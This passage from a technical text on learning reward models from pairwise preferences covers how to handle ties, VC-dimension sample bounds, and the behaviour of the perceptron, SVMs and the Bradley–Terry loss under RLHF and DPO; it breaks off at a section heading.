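If people can declare ties, the simplest remedy is to drop the tied pairs. The remaining pairs are independent draws from the distribution of pairs without ties, so the halfspace theorem covers them. Keeping n comparisons requires collecting about n/(1 − p), where p is now the share of comparisons that are ties of any kind. If p is 10%, keeping 1,000 comparisons requires collecting about 1,111. Because the number of ties varies by chance, being about 98% sure of keeping 1,000 takes about 1,135 comparisons.

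The learner does not need these extra comparisons if ties do not count as prediction errors. The error over all pairs is then 1 − p times the error on the pairs without ties, so the learner can have a slightly higher error on those pairs. The number of comparisons needed is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted error, so the higher permitted error offsets the increase caused by ties. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) also does not count ties as errors.

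Developers often drop close pairs along with exact ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when training Llama 3 with DPO. This is sensible when close comparisons produce unreliable labels, but with noise-free labels it discards some of the most useful data. In the two-feature case, when the second option is better on one feature and worse on the other, the score gap equals the sum of the gain and the loss, multiplied by the distance between the true value of a and the pair's cut. That sum is at most 2, so dropping every pair with a gap below 0.1 removes every cut within 0.05 of the true value. The learner then cannot narrow a down to an interval shorter than 0.1, no matter how many comparisons remain.

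Recording a tie as a third answer keeps this information. If people declare a tie only when w*·Δ is exactly zero, each tie gives an equation instead of an inequality. A tie at Δ = (0.3, −0.7) gives a = 0.7, and with m features, m − 1 independent ties determine the weights. Pairs with identical features still provide no information, but they now give the equation 0 = 0 instead of making the linear program infeasible.

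People often call options equal when they are only close. If someone declares a tie whenever the score gap is at most 0.1, the earlier answers A and B, with a gap of 0.07, are tied. Treating that tie as the exact equation w·Δ = 0 would wrongly give a = 0.636. The tie shows only that w·Δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which puts a between 0.545 and 0.727. That interval is half as long as the one from 0.636 to 1 that a forced choice would have left. If the learner does not know the threshold, it can treat it as another unknown in the same linear program.

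Systems that train on the Bradley–Terry loss often label ties 0.5, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues do. This does not always show a clear benefit over dropping ties. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, tested both approaches on three puzzles, with five runs of each. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties reduced a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the paper's own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so neither difference is clear. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also compared dropping ties with counting them as half a vote for each chatbot. Telling closely matched chatbots apart took thousands of votes either way.

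*EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, turns some ties into two training examples with opposite labels, because two images can tie overall when each is better in a different respect. If the model gives each image a single score, the combined loss on the two examples is lowest when the scores are equal. The examples then have the same effect as two examples labelled 0.5, so the model cannot learn from them which image is better in which respect.

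### Models that predict ties

A more elaborate remedy is to give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed such an extension of the Bradley–Terry model in 1967:

Pr(x′ preferred to x) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−w·Δ)).

The probability that x wins has the same form with the sign of w·Δ reversed, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter θ is at least 1. At θ = 1, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Larger values make ties more likely. Two options with equal scores tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half at θ = 3. Identical-feature pairs therefore provide information only about θ in this model. If people call 60% of them ties, θ is about 4, whatever the weights are.

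Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied this model to chatbot training. They considered the case where people's judgments follow the model, but the developer makes them pick a winner even when they see a tie, so they pick at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers underestimates the score gaps. With θ = 5, for instance, their formula implies that the estimated gap is about 0.58 when the true gap is 1.

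This bias matters less for predicting which option wins than for systems that use the size of the reward, for example to weigh it against a penalty. Larger true gaps still produce larger learned gaps, so with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, every pair keeps its order. For a linear reward with small gaps, all the weights shrink by nearly the same factor, and fixing the scale of the weights undoes this.

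The experiments in the same paper are modest by current standards. In a simulation with a known reward, the model with ties estimated score gaps more accurately than Bradley–Terry, by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. The researchers then applied a correction for the bias to an existing dataset of human preferences without ties. The correction raised a very small language model's test accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. Two AI judges also compared a larger model trained with the same correction to one trained by ordinary DPO, and they preferred the corrected model's replies in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner.

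To test the model on data with ties, the researchers used the language models Llama 3 and Qwen2 to identify equally good replies among the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 identified 847 ties and Qwen2 3,553. Because there were so few, they trained on smaller mixtures with a higher share of ties. The advantage of the model with ties grew with that share and was clearest when all the pairs were ties. The tie rates in the full dataset, about 0.5% and 2.2%, fit the chosen θ poorly. At θ = 5, the model predicts ties in two thirds of evenly matched pairs and about a fifth of pairs with a gap of 3. The improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from some other effect of the changed loss. The researchers considered the lack of human-labelled ties the main limitation.

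In the same year, Chen and colleagues showed more clearly how ties affect trained models. They had a language model produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. When they trained with ordinary DPO and labelled the slightly better translation in each tie as the winner, including the ties made the final translations worse. Including them did not make the translations worse when they trained with the Rao–Kupper model or a similar one that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970.

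A model trained only on clear pairs also tended to give large score gaps to ties it had not seen. In one setting, its score gaps on tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. When the task was to tell ties from clear pairs, it recognised 33% of the ties, compared with 72% for the Rao–Kupper version. However, the Rao–Kupper version was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87%.

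Later work on video found the same pattern. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often leaves sizeable score gaps between tied videos, and that the model with ties, at θ = 5, nearly removes them. *SoliReward* (2025) creates ties by pairing good videos with other good videos. Training only on winners and losers keeps pushing their scores apart, which can give a few videos extreme scores that a video generator then learns to exploit. The added ties keep the scores of good videos close to each other.

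## How many comparisons are enough

If ties are excluded or labeled by a fixed rule, predicting noise-free comparisons is exactly the halfspace problem, so known results on halfspaces give a sufficient number of comparisons. That number depends on the permitted error ε, the permitted failure probability δ, and how flexible the set of possible rewards is. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility by counting the labelings that the weights can produce, because the weight vectors themselves are infinite in number.

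### The VC dimension of a linear reward

A set of n difference vectors has 2ⁿ possible labelings. The class of rewards "shatters" the set if, for each labeling, some permitted weights reproduce it. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. On a shattered set, answers to some pairs give no information about the others, since weights exist for every combination of answers.

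Suppose first that weights can have either sign and there is no offset. The m unit vectors, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, form a shattered set, because w·Δ for the i-th one is wᵢ, whose sign we can choose freely. No set of m + 1 vectors is shattered. In m dimensions, any m + 1 vectors satisfy some equation c₁Δ₁ + … + cₘ₊₁Δₘ₊₁ = 0 with coefficients that are not all zero. Label a vector 1 if its coefficient is positive and 0 otherwise. Weights that reproduced these labels would make every nonzero cᵢ(w·Δᵢ) positive, but these terms must add up to zero. No weights can therefore reproduce the labels, so d = m.

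An offset raises this to m + 1, because it acts as a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1.

If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as Ge and colleagues require, d falls to m − 1. To shatter m − 1 vectors, let the i-th vector have 1 in position i, −1 in the last position and zeros elsewhere. Its label is 1 exactly when wᵢ exceeds wₘ. For any choice of labels, we can set each wᵢ above or below wₘ to match, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

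To see that m vectors are too many, recall that each comparison cuts the set of permitted weights along a flat boundary. Weights in the same region give the same labels, so there are no more labelings than regions. Let R(n, k) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make in k dimensions. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most R(n − 1, k − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Therefore

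R(n, k) ≤ R(n − 1, k) + R(n − 1, k − 1),

which gives at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The permitted weights have m − 1 dimensions, since the last weight is 1 minus the others. With m vectors and k = m − 1, the sum is 2ᵐ − 1, one short of the number of labelings. For three features, three lines cut the triangle of weights into at most seven regions, but three vectors have eight labelings.

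The count also holds if the second option wins every tie. Weights exactly on a boundary can then produce an additional labeling, but moving every boundary slightly puts those weights inside a region.

### The 1989 theorem

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that any learner that returns consistent weights succeeds if it has at least

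max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

comparisons. This holds for every distribution of pairs, and it does not matter which consistent weights the learner picks.

The reason is easiest to see when there are finitely many possible rewards, say N. A reward with error above ε gets a random comparison right with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n independent comparisons with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one such reward agrees with all n is therefore at most Ne^(−εn). This bound is below δ once n exceeds (1/ε) ln(N/δ). For example, if the weight a for the first of two features can only take the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, then 153 comparisons suffice for ε = δ = 0.05.

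With infinitely many rewards, N has to give way to the number of labelings. Blumer and colleagues imagine drawing a second batch of n comparisons. If some bad weights fit the whole first batch, they will probably make at least εn/2 mistakes on the second. Now mix the two batches and deal them out again at random. For a given set of mistakes, the chance that all of them land in the second batch is at most 2^(−εn/2). Only the labelings of these 2n comparisons matter now, and by the same sum of binomial coefficients as before, there are at most C(2n, 0) + … + C(2n, d) of them. The probability of failure is therefore at most

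2 × [C(2n, 0) + … + C(2n, d)] × 2^(−εn/2).

The sum grows like a polynomial of degree d in n while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product soon becomes small. The theorem is a simplified version of this bound.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the first term of the theorem is about 426 and the second about 1,284 times d. Two non-negative weights that sum to 1 have d = 1 and need 1,284 comparisons. A linear layer with 4,096 weights of either sign, a common width for language models with seven or eight billion parameters, needs about 5.3 million. Greater confidence often requires no additional comparisons, because the larger term does not contain δ. For d = 1, the same 1,284 comparisons would suffice for δ = 0.00003. Greater accuracy does require more, and halving ε raises the number for d = 1 to 2,888.

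### Sufficient numbers are not forecasts

These numbers are enough in the worst case, but far fewer comparisons often suffice. Part of the excess comes from simplifying the algebra. Putting d = 1 directly into the failure bound above brings it below 5% at 625 comparisons instead of 1,284.

A more direct argument gives an even better bound. With two features, an estimate of a can only be too high or too low. Suppose an interval just above the true a contains the cuts of a share ε of all pairs. A consistent estimate can lie beyond this interval only if none of the n comparisons had its cut there, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same is true below the true a, so the learner fails with probability at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove this for any two weights, including negative ones,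 with no offset. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent estimate has error at most ln(2/δ)/n. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 comparisons are enough.

The theorem is also loose for large models. If the learned and true rewards both have 4,096 weights stored as 16-bit numbers, there are 2^65,536 possible rewards, and the formula for finitely many rewards gives about 909,000 comparisons. This is less than a fifth of the theorem's 5.3 million.

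Preference datasets are often smaller than either figure. For example, Liu, Ge and Zhu looked for ties in human preference data containing more than 160,000 pairs. For 4,096 weights and 160,000 noise-free comparisons, the 1989 theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 82%. The guarantee reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing, at about 308,000 comparisons. A model trained on 160,000 comparisons may still do well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

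The data at hand may also require far fewer comparisons than the worst case. If the difference vectors all lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, for example because many activations move together, then d is at most 100, however many weights the model has. Other guarantees depend on the margin, meaning the size of the score gaps, and not on the number of features.

### What no learner can avoid

Any method needs a minimum number of comparisons in the worst case. Suppose that a little over 5% of pairs have one difference vector and the rest have another, and that the answer to the common pair does not determine the answer to the rare one. A learner that never sees the rare pair has to guess its answer. From this, Blumer and colleagues derive a minimum of ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) comparisons, which is 57 for ε = δ = 0.05. So with two features, the worst case requires between 57 and 74 comparisons, and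 the general theorem's bound is at least 17 times the number needed.

The second lower bound grows with d. If all pairs are drawn uniformly from a shattered set of d vectors, the learner can only guess on the vectors it has not seen. For ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 0.805d comparisons, or 3,298 for 4,096 weights. But this bound hardly changes as ε shrinks.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, fixed this by making most of the shattered set rare. One vector has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Most comparisons then repeat a known answer, so the learner needs many of them to see enough of the rare vectors. They proved that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) comparisons if ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100.

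The constant 32 makes this lower bound weak for moderate ε. With 4,096 weights and δ = 0.01, it gives 2,560 comparisons at ε = 0.05, fewer than the 3,609 from the older bound. At ε = 0.01, it gives 12,797, more than the older bound's 3,933. The 1989 upper bound at ε = 0.01 is nearly 34 million, about 2,600 times as many as 12,797. The logarithm in the upper bound accounts for a factor of about ten in this gap, and the rest comes from constants that nobody had tried hard to improve.

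### The logarithmic factor

Ge and colleagues write in their proof that halfspaces are learnable from a number of comparisons proportional to

(m + log(1/δ)) / ε,

and credit this to Blumer and colleagues. The rate is correct, but the credit is not. In the 1989 theorem, the VC dimension is multiplied by log(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues even listed it as an open problem whether any efficient algorithm for halfspaces could do without this factor. The mistake does not affect Ge and colleagues' conclusion that linear rewards are efficiently learnable, since both rates are polynomial.

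No bound without the logarithm can cover every consistent learner, as the 1989 theorem does. Kontorovich and Larsen show this with points spaced evenly around a circle. The true halfspace labels all of them 1, but for each point, another halfspace cuts off that point alone and labels it 0. A consistent learner can therefore be wrong about any point it has not seen. With 100 equally likely points, 300 draws leave about five unseen on average, and it takes about 460 draws (100 × ln 100) to reduce that average to one. They place many such circles in separate pairs of dimensions to prove that some consistent halfspaces have an error of order d ln(n/d)/n.

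The construction needs an offset, which comparisons do not have. A feature on which the second option always leads by the same amount can replace it, so the result carries over to comparisons with three or more features and weights of either sign. The result also carries over to non-negative weights that sum to 1, because adding c to the second option's lead on every feature increases its lead in score by exactly c, whatever the weights are, and this constant replaces the offset. With two features, there is no logarithmic factor in n, as the bound of ln(2/δ)/n shows.

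Such distributions are contrived. Balcan and Long proved in 2013 that, for weights without an offset, every consistent learner achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant, if the data are isotropic and log-concave. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) derives their theorem from a more general result. Isotropic data are centred on zero with the same variance in every direction. Log-concave distributions include the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. A language model's activations are seldom isotropic, but a linear change of coordinates can make them so without changing which halfspaces are available, as long as the weights can be positive or negative.

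#### Majority votes

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed the logarithm for every distribution. Its method, which builds on work by Hans Simon, trains many consistent classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. The result applies to any class with a finite VC dimension, so it covers weights without an offset and non-negative weights.

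*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows that a much simpler vote is enough. It splits the data into three equal parts, trains one consistent classifier on each, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. In the circle example, each classifier may be wrong about some point it has not seen, but two classifiers trained on separate data will rarely be wrong about the same point. The proof gives a bound on this overlap that has no logarithmic factor.

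The theorem with the optimal rate bounds the error by 10⁷ × (d + log(1/δ))/n, so guaranteeing ε = δ = 0.05 with 4,096 weights would take about 820 billion comparisons. The 1989 theorem requires fewer for any ε that could matter in practice. The large constant comes from the proof and is not an estimate of how well the method works.

A vote also does not provide a reward model, because it predicts comparisons without scoring the options, and its predictions can contain cycles. Take options A, B and C with features (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), and three rewards that each put all their weight on a different feature. Two of the rewards prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Ge and colleagues define learning as returning a utility function, so a vote does not meet their definition.

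#### Maximum-margin weights

A support vector machine computes the maximum-margin weights, which are the consistent weights of fixed length that make the smallest score gap in the training data as large as possible. These weights define an ordinary linear reward. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that these weights achieve the rate without the logarithm, settling a question Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974. *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) had come close, replacing log(1/ε) with log d by taking a vote among three support vector machines.

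The proof relies on the fact that a few training points determine the maximum-margin halfspace. We can delete any of the others without changing it. Suppose that ℓ points always suffice, and imagine adding the fresh test point to the n training points. If the test point is not one of the ℓ that determine the halfspace for all n + 1 points, then leaving it out changes nothing, and the halfspace labels it correctly. Every point is equally likely to be the test point, so the expected error is at most ℓ/(n + 1). Bousquet and colleagues strengthened this from an average to a guarantee with probability 1 − δ. For n > 2ℓ, the error is below

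(2/(n − 2ℓ)) × (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

They state the result for halfspaces with an offset in m dimensions, where ℓ = m + 1. Without an offset, it still holds with ℓ = m. Each difference vector is the winner's features minus the loser's, and the maximum-margin weights are a sum of positive multiples of the difference vectors with the smallest score gap. In m dimensions, any such sum can be rewritten using at most m of the vectors, so the corresponding comparisons determine the weights. If several such sets of comparisons would work, picking the first in a fixed order ensures that deleting comparisons outside that set does not change the choice.

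The argument also holds when the weights must be non-negative. The sum may then include unit vectors for weights held at zero, but these come from the non-negativity constraint, not from comparisons, so ℓ is still at most m. The learner can rescale the weights to sum to 1 afterwards. Ties have to be left out, as with a linear program that must reproduce every label.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the bounds compare as follows:

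| Weights | VC dimension | Enough for any consistent weights (Blumer and colleagues) | Enough for maximum-margin weights (from Bousquet and colleagues) | Minimum for any learner (Blumer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, non-negative | 1 | 1,284 | 235 | 57 |
| 6, non-negative | 5 | 6,418 | 465 | 57 |
| 768, either sign | 768 | 986,000 | 44,000 | 619 |
| 4,096, either sign | 4,096 | 5.3 million | 235,000 | 3,298 |

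The improvement matters for datasets of realistic size. With 4,096 weights and 160,000 noise-free comparisons, choosing the maximum-margin weights instead of arbitrary consistent ones lowers the error bound from 82% to 7.5%. Real human answers contain noise, so neither figure applies to them directly.

The bound ℓ/(n + 1) implies that about m/ε comparisons are enough for a model with m weights to reach an average error of ε. For a 5% error, that is 20 comparisons per weight, or about 82,000 for 4,096 weights. In the worst case, methods that return a linear classifier have little room to improve on this. Long and Long (2020) proved in *On the Complexity of Proper Distribution-Free Learning of Linear Classifiers* that no such method can guarantee an expected error below (d − o(1))/n, where d is the number of dimensions and o(1) shrinks to zero.

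In the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, each participant answered about 40 comparisons between policies with six features. If the answers had been noise-free and the pairs random, the same rule would give maximum-margin weights an expected error of at most 6/41, or about 15%. The fitted weights mispredicted 24% of further answers. The study used a different fitting method, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking more questions would not have removed all the errors.

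## Computing the weights, and what the Bradley–Terry loss does on noise-free data

The bounds on the number of comparisons assume that a program can find weights that reproduce every training label. In their slides, Ge and colleagues list three ways to do this: linear programming, the perceptron and support vector machines. Developers of reward models mostly use gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss instead, but with noise-free data the weights never converge.

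It helps to write each comparison as the winner's features minus the loser's. Call this vector z, so that z = Δ if the second option wins and z = −Δ if the first wins. Weights are then consistent if w·z > 0 for every comparison. The three earlier comparisons of accuracy and brevity become

z₁ = (0.2, −0.3), z₂ = (−0.1, 0.3), z₃ = (0.4, −0.7).

They allow any weight on accuracy between 0.636 and 0.75, and the true weight is 0.7.

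### Linear programming

Requiring w·z ≥ 1 instead of w·z > 0 excludes no rankings, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning*. If consistent weights have a smallest gap of γ, dividing them by γ makes every gap at least 1. With non-negative weights, the whole program is to find w such that

- w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every comparison i
- wⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature j.

Any solution will do, so there is nothing to maximise. Dividing the solution by the sum of its entries makes the weights sum to 1. In the example, (20, 10) satisfies all three comparisons with a gap of exactly 1, and dividing it by 30 gives (0.667, 0.333). A solver could also return (70, 30), which gives the true weights, (0.7, 0.3).

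The running time is polynomial in the number of comparisons, the number of features and the number of bits needed to write the data down. Blumer and colleagues used Narendra Karmarkar's algorithm for this step of their proof that halfspaces are efficiently learnable. They noted that its polynomial guarantee holds only if arithmetic is counted as taking longer on longer numbers. In 1989 they left the question open for the case where every operation counts as one step regardless of precision. Precision is rarely an obstacle for preference data, because a feature difference rounded to two decimal places fits in eight bits.

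### The perceptron

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with all weights at zero and goes through the comparisons repeatedly. Whenever w·z ≤ 0, it replaces w with w + z. This raises the gap on that pair by the squared length of z, though it may lower the gap on others. Cycling through the three comparisons in order takes 20 updates and ends at (0.8, 0.4), which again becomes (0.667, 0.333) when rescaled to sum to 1.

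Albert Novikoff's 1962 bound limits the number of updates. Let R be the length of the longest z, and let u be consistent weights of length 1 with smallest gap γ. Each update adds z to w, so it raises u·w by at least γ. It also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the perceptron only updates when w·z is zero or negative. After T updates,

γT ≤ u·w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ R√T,

and therefore T ≤ (R/γ)². In the example, the best choice of u gives a limit of 325 updates, far above the 20 needed. If every z first has its length rescaled to 1, the limit becomes 1/γ², the form in *Machine Learning 7*, a set of lecture notes.

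Small margins can make the perceptron extremely slow. Suppose a person values each of 20 features three times as much as the next. In 19 comparisons, the winner leads by 0.5 on one feature and the loser leads by 1 on the next. In the twentieth, the winner leads by 1 on the last feature and the options are otherwise equal. Weights that fit all 20 comparisons must be positive, with each more than twice the next. The perceptron changes the last weight only by whole units, so that weight must end at 1 or more, and the first must exceed 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Only one comparison affects the first weight, and each update on it adds 0.5. The perceptron therefore needs more than a million updates to fit 20 comparisons, and each additional feature doubles that number.

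Linear programming avoids this because its running time depends on the number of digits in the weights, which here grows only linearly with the number of features. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend it when margins may be tiny, but add that the perceptron converges quickly on many natural datasets. The perceptron also needs only one comparison in memory at a time.

### Maximum-margin weights and negative weights

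A support vector machine solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every comparison i.

When the smallest gap must be at least 1, the shortest weights have the largest gap relative to their length, so they give the widest possible margin, 1/‖w‖. In the example, these weights are (20, 10), with a margin of about 0.045. Finding them is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well. Their error falls at the optimal rate as the number of comparisons grows, which arbitrary consistent weights may not achieve. However, the solution depends on the units of the features. Multiplying one feature by 20 leaves the available rankings unchanged, since its weight can shrink by the same factor, but it can change which ranking has the widest margin.

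Neither the perceptron nor this program keeps the weights non-negative. If the data contain only the first and third comparisons, the perceptron stops after one update at (0.2, −0.3), and the maximum-margin weights point in the same direction. Both rank the two pairs correctly but give brevity a negative weight. The guarantee for prediction barely changes, because allowing either sign raises the VC dimension only from m − 1 to m. However, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 reverses every ranking if their sum is negative. The perceptron's weights sum to −0.1, and dividing by that gives (−2, 3).

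Adding the constraint wⱼ ≥ 0 to the quadratic program rules out negative weights. The solution for the two comparisons is then (5, 0), which gives brevity zero weight. For the perceptron, a developer can add one invented comparison per feature, in which the winner scores higher on that feature and ties on the others.

### Why the Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum

The usual training objective for reward models is the average Bradley–Terry loss,

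L(w) = (1/n) × [log(1 + exp(−w·z₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(−w·zₙ))].

For a linear reward, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on the difference vectors zᵢ. If some weights w rank every pair strictly correctly, the loss has no minimum. Every w·zᵢ is then positive, so multiplying w by an ever larger constant c brings the loss toward zero. No finite weights reach zero, because each term of the loss is the logarithm of a number above 1.

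With the true weights (0.7, 0.3), the average loss on the three comparisons is 0.670. Multiplying the weights by 10 lowers the loss to 0.492, and multiplying by 100 lowers it to 0.045, but neither changes the rankings.

The problem remains when people also indicate how much better one reply is than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proves that two losses designed for such feedback also have unbounded solutions unless the developer adds a regularisation term, which penalises large values.

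### Where gradient descent goes

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the weights when training continues anyway. For any starting point and any small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ solves the maximum-margin problem above and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction.

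Each step adds a multiple of every vector zᵢ to w, in proportion to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer for that pair. Once the gaps are large, this probability is about exp(−w·zᵢ), so a pair with a gap of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a gap of 10. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest gaps matter, and the maximum-margin weights are a positive combination of those pairs' vectors.

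The direction converges very slowly. Over t steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction typically falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the direction has converged. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but the error in direction only by about half, and halving that error again takes about a trillion steps in total.

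The loss on held-out data can also be misleading. As the weights grow, the loss increases on any pair that the maximum-margin weights misrank, even while the number of misranked pairs falls. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classifier. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the training data, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training.

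The choice of optimiser also matters. In one experiment, Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight, fitted all the training points but did not approach the maximum-margin direction. A linear reward trained with Adam can therefore be consistent without having the better guarantee for maximum-margin weights.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to language models. It compares a linear reward on frozen activations with the implicit reward in DPO, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to a reply's tokens. In a simplified case where replies are one token long, gradient descent fits the training data perfectly with either reward. On tokens that don't appear in the training data, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy. The linear reward eventually ranks correctly every pair that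 the maximum-margin weights rank correctly, so its success depends on the activations.

In a test that used full sentences and trained all the layers, models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement. Models with a linear output layer and models with implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the models with a linear output layer still ranked all of them correctly, but those with implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

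### What the scale of the reward reflects

Suppose two developers train on the same noise-free comparisons, one for a thousand steps and the other for a million. The formula of Soudry and colleagues implies that the second developer's score gaps will be about twice as large. A gap of 3 becomes 6, which raises the predicted probability of the winner from 95% to 99.8%. The larger gaps reflect only the extra training, not greater certainty among the people who supplied the comparisons. A stronger penalty on the weights would have shrunk the gaps.

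A lead of 0.07 produces the same noise-free label as a lead of 0.7, so the labels do not record how strong a preference is. Within one linear model, the ratio of two score gaps can still be meaningful, because it depends on the direction of the weights and not on their length. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from images, trains on the ranking of rewards and treats their absolute scale as generally meaningless. Razin and colleagues divide score gaps by the standard deviation of the rewards before comparing models.

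Fixing the scale in advance stops the weights from growing, but it can produce wrong rankings. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, no gap exceeds 1, and over that range the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. Minimising it is then close to maximising the average gap, which can leave some pairs in the wrong order. In the three-comparison example, the lowest loss under this constraint is at (1, 0), which misranks the second pair although consistent weights exist. Multiplying all gaps by β = 100 moves the minimum to about (0.678, 0.322), which ranks all three pairs correctly. A strong penalty on the length of the weights can cause the same error, since it also keeps the gaps small.

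### Deterministic preferences and the KL penalty

The scale matters once a developer uses the reward to train a language model. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), looks for a policy π, the probabilities with which the model gives each reply, that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives reply y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ), where r is the reward. Doubling all rewards therefore has the same effect as halving τ.

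Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a reply y that people always prefer to y′. The Bradley–Terry model can reproduce a preference probability of 1 only if the reward gap between y and y′ is infinite. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero, however large the penalty weight τ is. The penalty therefore restrains the policy less as preferences become more deterministic.

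Small samples can have this effect even when people disagree. If people prefer y 80% of the time, three independent answers will all favour it with probability 51%. Fitting those answers exactly also requires an infinite gap.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF often avoids this in practice because the reward model is underfitted. Developers regularise it or stop training early, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Its implicit reward is τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and as the gap in this reward between the winning and losing replies grows without limit, the losing reply's probability falls towards zero.

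One test of this used three options and one answer for each pair, in which a beat b, and both a and b beat c. DPO converged to always choosing a for every value of τ tested. In another test, the probability of an option that had never won fell to zero under DPO. This could matter for language models, since a dataset covers few of the possible replies, and many of the replies it does cover will never have won a comparison. The experiments did not involve language models.

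### Remedies for unlimited rewards

For a separate reward model, the simplest remedy is to add λ‖w‖² to the loss, which guarantees that some finite w minimizes it. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Saharon Rosset and colleagues that the direction of this w approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ shrinks to zero. A larger λ generally gives a different direction.

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead penalises the squared rewards of both options in each pair. The penalty also fixes the zero of the reward scale, which comparisons alone do not determine. Where zero falls depends on the penalty and the training pairs, not on what people find acceptable.

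Another option is to use a different loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modelling as binary classification, which allows many losses besides the logistic one. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − w·z), is zero once the gap w·z reaches 1. In the example, the weights (20, 10) already bring it to zero, so larger weights can't reduce it.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives each pair its own margin m and uses the loss log(1 + exp(−(w·z − m))). Early in training, this makes pairs with large margins contribute more to each step, but the loss still keeps falling for as long as consistent weights grow. Late in training, m only multiplies a pair's contribution by the constant exp(m), so the reasoning of Soudry and colleagues suggests that the margins don't change the final direction.

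#### Identity preference optimisation

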